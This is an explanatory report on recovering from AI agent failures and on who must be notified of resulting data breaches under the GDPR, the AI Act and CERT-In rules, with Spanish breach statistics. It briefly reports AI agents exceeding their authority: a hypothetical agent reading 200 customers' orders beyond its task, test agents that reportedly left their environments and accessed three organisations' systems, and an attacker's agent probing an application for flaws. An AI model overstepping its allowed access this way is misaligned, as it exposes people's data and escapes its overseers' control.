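Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences prevented 14 and detected another five only afterwards, while Cordon prevented all 45. In a separate test with five failed tasks, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 checks. These are small sets of prepared cases, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how Cordon would handle unfamiliar failures.

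Cordon also reduced average task time by 25% to 28% compared with the unprotected agent, excluding waits for human approval. In a real company, those waits could easily exceed the time saved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon can't reverse an outside action after releasing it.

Perera and colleagues compared their saga-based system, RAC, with methods in which a language model plans the recovery. On complex problems, RAC outperformed them by a factor of 1.5 to 8 or more in both response time and the amount of text the model processed. RAC first retries a failed step, then looks for an alternative, and compensates only if both fail. It takes the compensating actions from developers' descriptions and uses a language model only when those are missing.

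Its main weakness is that if it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. If the complaints agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger, the software could ignore the email because nothing can undo it, and report a successful rollback. The company should therefore label every tool as harmless, reversible, compensable or irreversible before the agent uses it, and have the software list any irreversible actions after each rollback.

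## Who must be told, and when

When the complaints agent emails one customer's file to another customer, the company may have to report the disclosure to a regulator and to the customer whose file it was. Its reporting duties depend on how the law classifies the failure.

### Incidents, breaches and serious incidents

- A **security incident** is an event that harms or threatens an organisation's systems or information, or violates its security policies. It need not concern personal data.
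- A **personal data breach**, under Article 4(12) of the GDPR, is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to them.
- A **serious incident**, under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires reports only about high-risk systems.

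| What the agent does | Security incident | Personal data breach | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a server of unreleased lamp designs without permission | Yes | No | No |
| Emails one customer's orders to another | Yes, in law | Yes | No |
| Ranks emergency calls and puts a heart attack last, and the caller dies | No | No | Yes |
| Uses an old complaint to refuse a customer instalments | No | No | Possibly |

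The misdirected email counts as a security incident because the GDPR defines every personal data breach as a breach of security. A security team that looks only for attackers may still ignore it, and then nobody tells the privacy officer.

The refused instalments are a case of unlawful processing without a breach. The company used the complaint for an incompatible purpose, but it lost no data and disclosed none to anyone unauthorised. The customer can complain and the regulator can fine the company, but there is no breach to notify. Credit assessment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the refusal might become reportable as an infringement of fundamental rights once the rules for such systems apply.

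Agents also produce cases that are hard to classify. Suppose the complaints agent reads 200 customers' orders to settle one complaint, and the data reach only the company's contracted model service. Arguably, the company collected too much data but had no breach, because no unauthorised person saw the data. But the access itself was arguably unauthorised, because the agent exceeded its task. Article 4(12) does not settle the question, so the company should at least record the event and assess the risk.

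An agent that deletes a live customer database also causes a breach, even if no outsider is involved and a backup later restores the data.

### What the GDPR requires

1. A processor that becomes aware of a breach tells the controller without undue delay, however small the risk.
2. The controller notifies the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
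3. If a high risk is likely, the controller also tells the people affected, without undue delay and in plain language. It may skip this if, for example, encryption makes the data unreadable to whoever has them.
4. The controller documents every breach, including those it does not report.

The company doesn't have to finish its investigation within 72 hours, because it can send the information in phases. This is common in Spain. In July 2026, 422 of the 730 new notifications submitted through the AEPD's online form were initial ones that the organisation was to complete later, according to the agency's monthly count of breach notifications, *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026).

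Data that look harmless can create a high risk. The AEPD describes criminals who obtain hotel bookings, contact the guests, claim that a payment has failed and ask for the money again. It says the hotels must notify both the agency and the guests, even though the intruders often get in through booking software that another company runs. A fraudster could use a leaked complaint in the same way, writing to the customer about the broken lamp and asking for card details to "complete the refund".

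### The deadlines in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor to controller | Without undue delay | In force |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller to regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware | In force |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller to people at high risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority | At most 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disrupted critical infrastructure | No practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
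| CERT-In's 2022 directions | Organisation in India to CERT-In | 6 hours after noticing a listed incident or hearing of it from others | In force |

Reporting deadlines differ because the rules serve different purposes. CERT-In needs early notice to help stop an attack, while an AI Act report depends on assessing whether the AI system caused the harm, which takes longer. One failure can require several reports. If an agent in a high-risk system leaks medical files and a patient comes to serious harm, the GDPR report will be due long before the AI Act report and will go to a different authority.

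The Digital Omnibus has not changed the 72-hour rule or the threshold for reporting. Its AI part has been in force since July, but the breach rules are in the part that is not yet law (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Talks on that part start once the European Parliament has its own position, which it should reach in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

| | Rule today | Council's position of October 2026 |
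|---|---|---|
| When to notify the regulator | Unless a risk is unlikely | Only if a high risk is likely |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| Where to report | Data protection authority | A national entry point that also accepts reports under other EU laws |

The Commission had also proposed 96 hours, but with a single reporting portal for the whole EU. The Council's presidency, which leads negotiations among governments, at first kept 72 hours, reasoning that if only high-risk breaches remained reportable, regulators should hear of them quickly. The presidency moved to 96 hours because several governments wanted more simplification, according to its June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that in February the EU's data protection authorities supported both the longer deadline and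 the higher threshold.

The higher threshold would probably matter more than the extra day. In July, organisations using the AEPD's form rated the consequences for people as high or very high in only 58 of 888 notifications, or about 7%. These ratings cover severity, while risk also depends on likelihood, and organisations may underrate their own breaches. Even so, regulators could stop hearing about many small disclosures, including most of an agent's misdirected emails. A regulator might then miss a fault in an agent that hundreds of shops use, because each shop would see only a few minor cases.

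### When the company becomes aware

Suppose a software firm runs the complaints agent for the company. On Monday the agent sends 12 customers' files to the wrong customer. The 72 hours could start at any of these times.

| Time | Event | Deadline if the company became aware then |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The agent sends the files, and its log records the recipient | Thursday, 10:00 |
| Monday, 16:00 | The software firm notices the error | Thursday, 16:00 |
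| Tuesday, 09:00 | The recipient complains by email, and the agent files the message as a new case | Friday, 09:00 |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The software firm tells the company's privacy officer | Friday, 15:00 |
| Tuesday, 17:00 | An employee checks the log and confirms the error | Friday, 17:00 |

The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022* on breach notification treat a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Under the guidelines, the controller may carry out a short investigation after a first hint of a breach, but should begin it promptly.

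An unread log entry on Monday morning therefore probably doesn't start the clock. The agent is a means of processing, not an employee, so the company doesn't automatically know what the agent logs. But the GDPR requires suitable security measures, and the guidelines expect organisations to be able to detect breaches. A company that never looks at its logs may avoid a late notification and still be at fault for poor security. If an employee had ignored an alarm from the log, the company would have a much weaker case.

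Tuesday's email is more difficult. The recipient plainly told the company what happened, writing to its complaints address, but no person has read the message. The company could argue that it knew nothing until an employee did. A regulator could reply that the company chose to have software open its mail and cannot gain time from that choice. The regulator's argument seems stronger, since otherwise a company could delay its deadlines by automating its inbox. The company should set up its software to forward any message about other people's data straight to an employee.

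The AEPD made a similar mistake without an AI agent. It sent documents with names, identity numbers and signatures to the wrong person, who alerted it on 2 April 2025. It didn't formally report the breach until 9 September, according to apd.cat's *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* (2026). The breach did not involve a high risk, but the current rule has no exception for moderate risks.

If a supplier discovers a breach first, the EDPB's guidelines treat the controller as aware once the supplier has informed it, so the clock would start on Tuesday at 15:00. A long delay by the supplier can move that start earlier. In December 2020, Ireland's data protection regulator fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000, partly for notifying late. Its US parent, acting as its processor, had identified a possible breach on 3 January 2019, but the Irish company learned of it only on 7 January because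 staff had not followed the internal procedure. The regulator decided that the Irish company should have been aware by 3 January. The decision is weaker authority for an independent supplier because those two companies belonged to the same group. The complaints company can reduce the uncertainty with a contract that requires the software firm to notify a named person within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.

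In this case the company should count from Tuesday at 09:00 and send an initial notification by Friday at 09:00. It can't call a risk unlikely, because the files contain addresses and remarks about people's lives. Whether it must also tell the 12 customers depends on what the files contain and who received them. The risk may be high for a customer who is hiding from somebody, and the company often can't tell this from an order record. Telling all 12 takes little effort and gives them a chance to protect themselves.

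If the incident is on CERT-In's list, an Indian company in the same position would have to report it by 21:00 on Tuesday, even if it counted the time from the supplier's message. Few companies could establish the scope of a breach by then, so the first report would have to be brief.

### The first agent breach notified in Spain

On 14 September 2026, the AEPD announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach in which an attacker apparently used an AI agent. The AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, by its deputy director Francisco Pérez Bes, describes the attack as the affected organisation reported it. The agent, which used a well-known language model, searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then searched the application for flaws by itself and found one that let it open invoices and change personal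 data.

Pérez Bes warns that this information comes only from the organisation's notification, which the agency still has to analyse. An attacker's use of a particular model doesn't mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider, or that the provider designed the model for attacks. Constantin (2026) notes in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the agency named neither the model nor the organisation. Investigators would also need to establish how the attacker got a working login, whose data the agent changed, and what evidence distinguishes an agent from a person using ordinary automated tools.

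Unlike in the failures of the complaints agent, the agent in this case belonged to the attacker. The AEPD describes a third party that used it to link several phases of an attack. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, infers that somebody directed the agent deliberately, unlike in recent incidents where AI companies' own agents left their test environments. The affected organisation has the same duty to notify in either situation, because under the GDPR that duty depends on what happened to the data, regardless of who or what did it.

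The AEPD says one notification cannot show a statistical trend, though it calls the case a significant sign that such attacks are no longer only theoretical. The agency received 3,949 notifications from January to July 2026, including 919 in July, compared with 2,765 in all of 2025. It attributes much of the increase to attacks on hotels and their booking software, so the higher totals are not clear evidence of a rise in AI attacks.

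The totals also can't show how many breaches involved agents, because the published list of causes has no category for them. An intrusion by an agent would count as unauthorised access, which organisations gave as a cause in 497 notifications in July. If the complaints agent emailed the wrong customer, the notification would probably be counted among the 53 about data sent by mistake. The AEPD's June edition lists 52 of those, so this kind of error stayed level while the total rose from 518 to 919. Earlier breaches may therefore have involved agents, even though the September case is the first in which an organisation recognised an agent and reported it.

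The agency's post reports a notification but no sanction. Few notifications in Spain lead to a formal investigation. According to apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025*, only 11 (0.4%) were referred for one, and the agency does not aim to penalise those who report. Hiding a breach is riskier, because under Article 83 a company that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AEPD's February guidance on agents is an interpretation of the GDPR, not an enforcement decision, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* (2026).

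### When only the developer knows

The organisation in Spain discovered its breach itself, whereas the Indian organisations in CERT-In's evaluation cases learned of theirs only from the AI developers. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) mentions a similar disclosure by Anthropic in July, after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A test environment had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet.

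European law doesn't clearly require a developer to tell an organisation that its AI agent has accessed the organisation's data. The developer is not the organisation's processor, so it doesn't have to inform the organisation under Article 33 of the GDPR. Until the organisation learns of the breach, its own 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't start, and the people in its records aren't told. The developer may be a controller for any personal data the agent copied into the developer's logs, but that doesn't clearly oblige it to warn the organisation the data came from. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The article doesn't require them to tell the victim, and an agent that reads some business records may not cause enough harm to count as a serious incident.

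In India, an organisation must report an incident to CERT-In within six hours of being told about it, so a message from a developer can start the victim's six-hour deadline. But the developer chooses whether to send that message, since CERT-In describes the disclosures it received as voluntary.

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that the developer may be the only one with evidence. Until it discloses the incident, the victim does not know to replace a leaked password, which criminals can also find. Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because reporting an incident brings bad publicity and staying silent does not. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that reports nothing had no incidents or did not look for them.

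A duty to report whatever they find also gives developers a reason to search less thoroughly, especially if reporting amounts to admitting unauthorised access under a hacking law. Lawmakers could require developers to review the logs of their internet-connected tests, and could reduce penalties for those who report promptly. Spain's low rate of referrals suggests that a regulator can receive thousands of reports without treating each as an admission of wrongdoing.

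Another objection is that if developers reported every doubtful visit, organisations would receive many useless warnings and might ignore a real one. An agent on the internet may visit thousands of sites, and its developer can't always tell a public page from a private one exposed by accident, or find out who owns it. A report could also spread details of a weakness before the site's owner has fixed it.

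The duty would be harder to justify for customers' agents than for a developer's own tests. A developer already has reason to read its test logs closely, but it would have to examine customers' work, including personal data it otherwise has no need to see, to find intrusions by their agents. It also would not see intrusions by criminals who run open-weight models themselves.

A narrow rule would avoid most of these problems. If a developer has confirmed that its own test agent opened non-public data, the rule could require it to tell the data's owner within 72 hours, or the national cybersecurity agency if it can't identify the owner. The developer often can't judge from outside whether the access was a personal data breach, so it would not have to decide. The owner would decide, and its own deadline would run from the developer's message.
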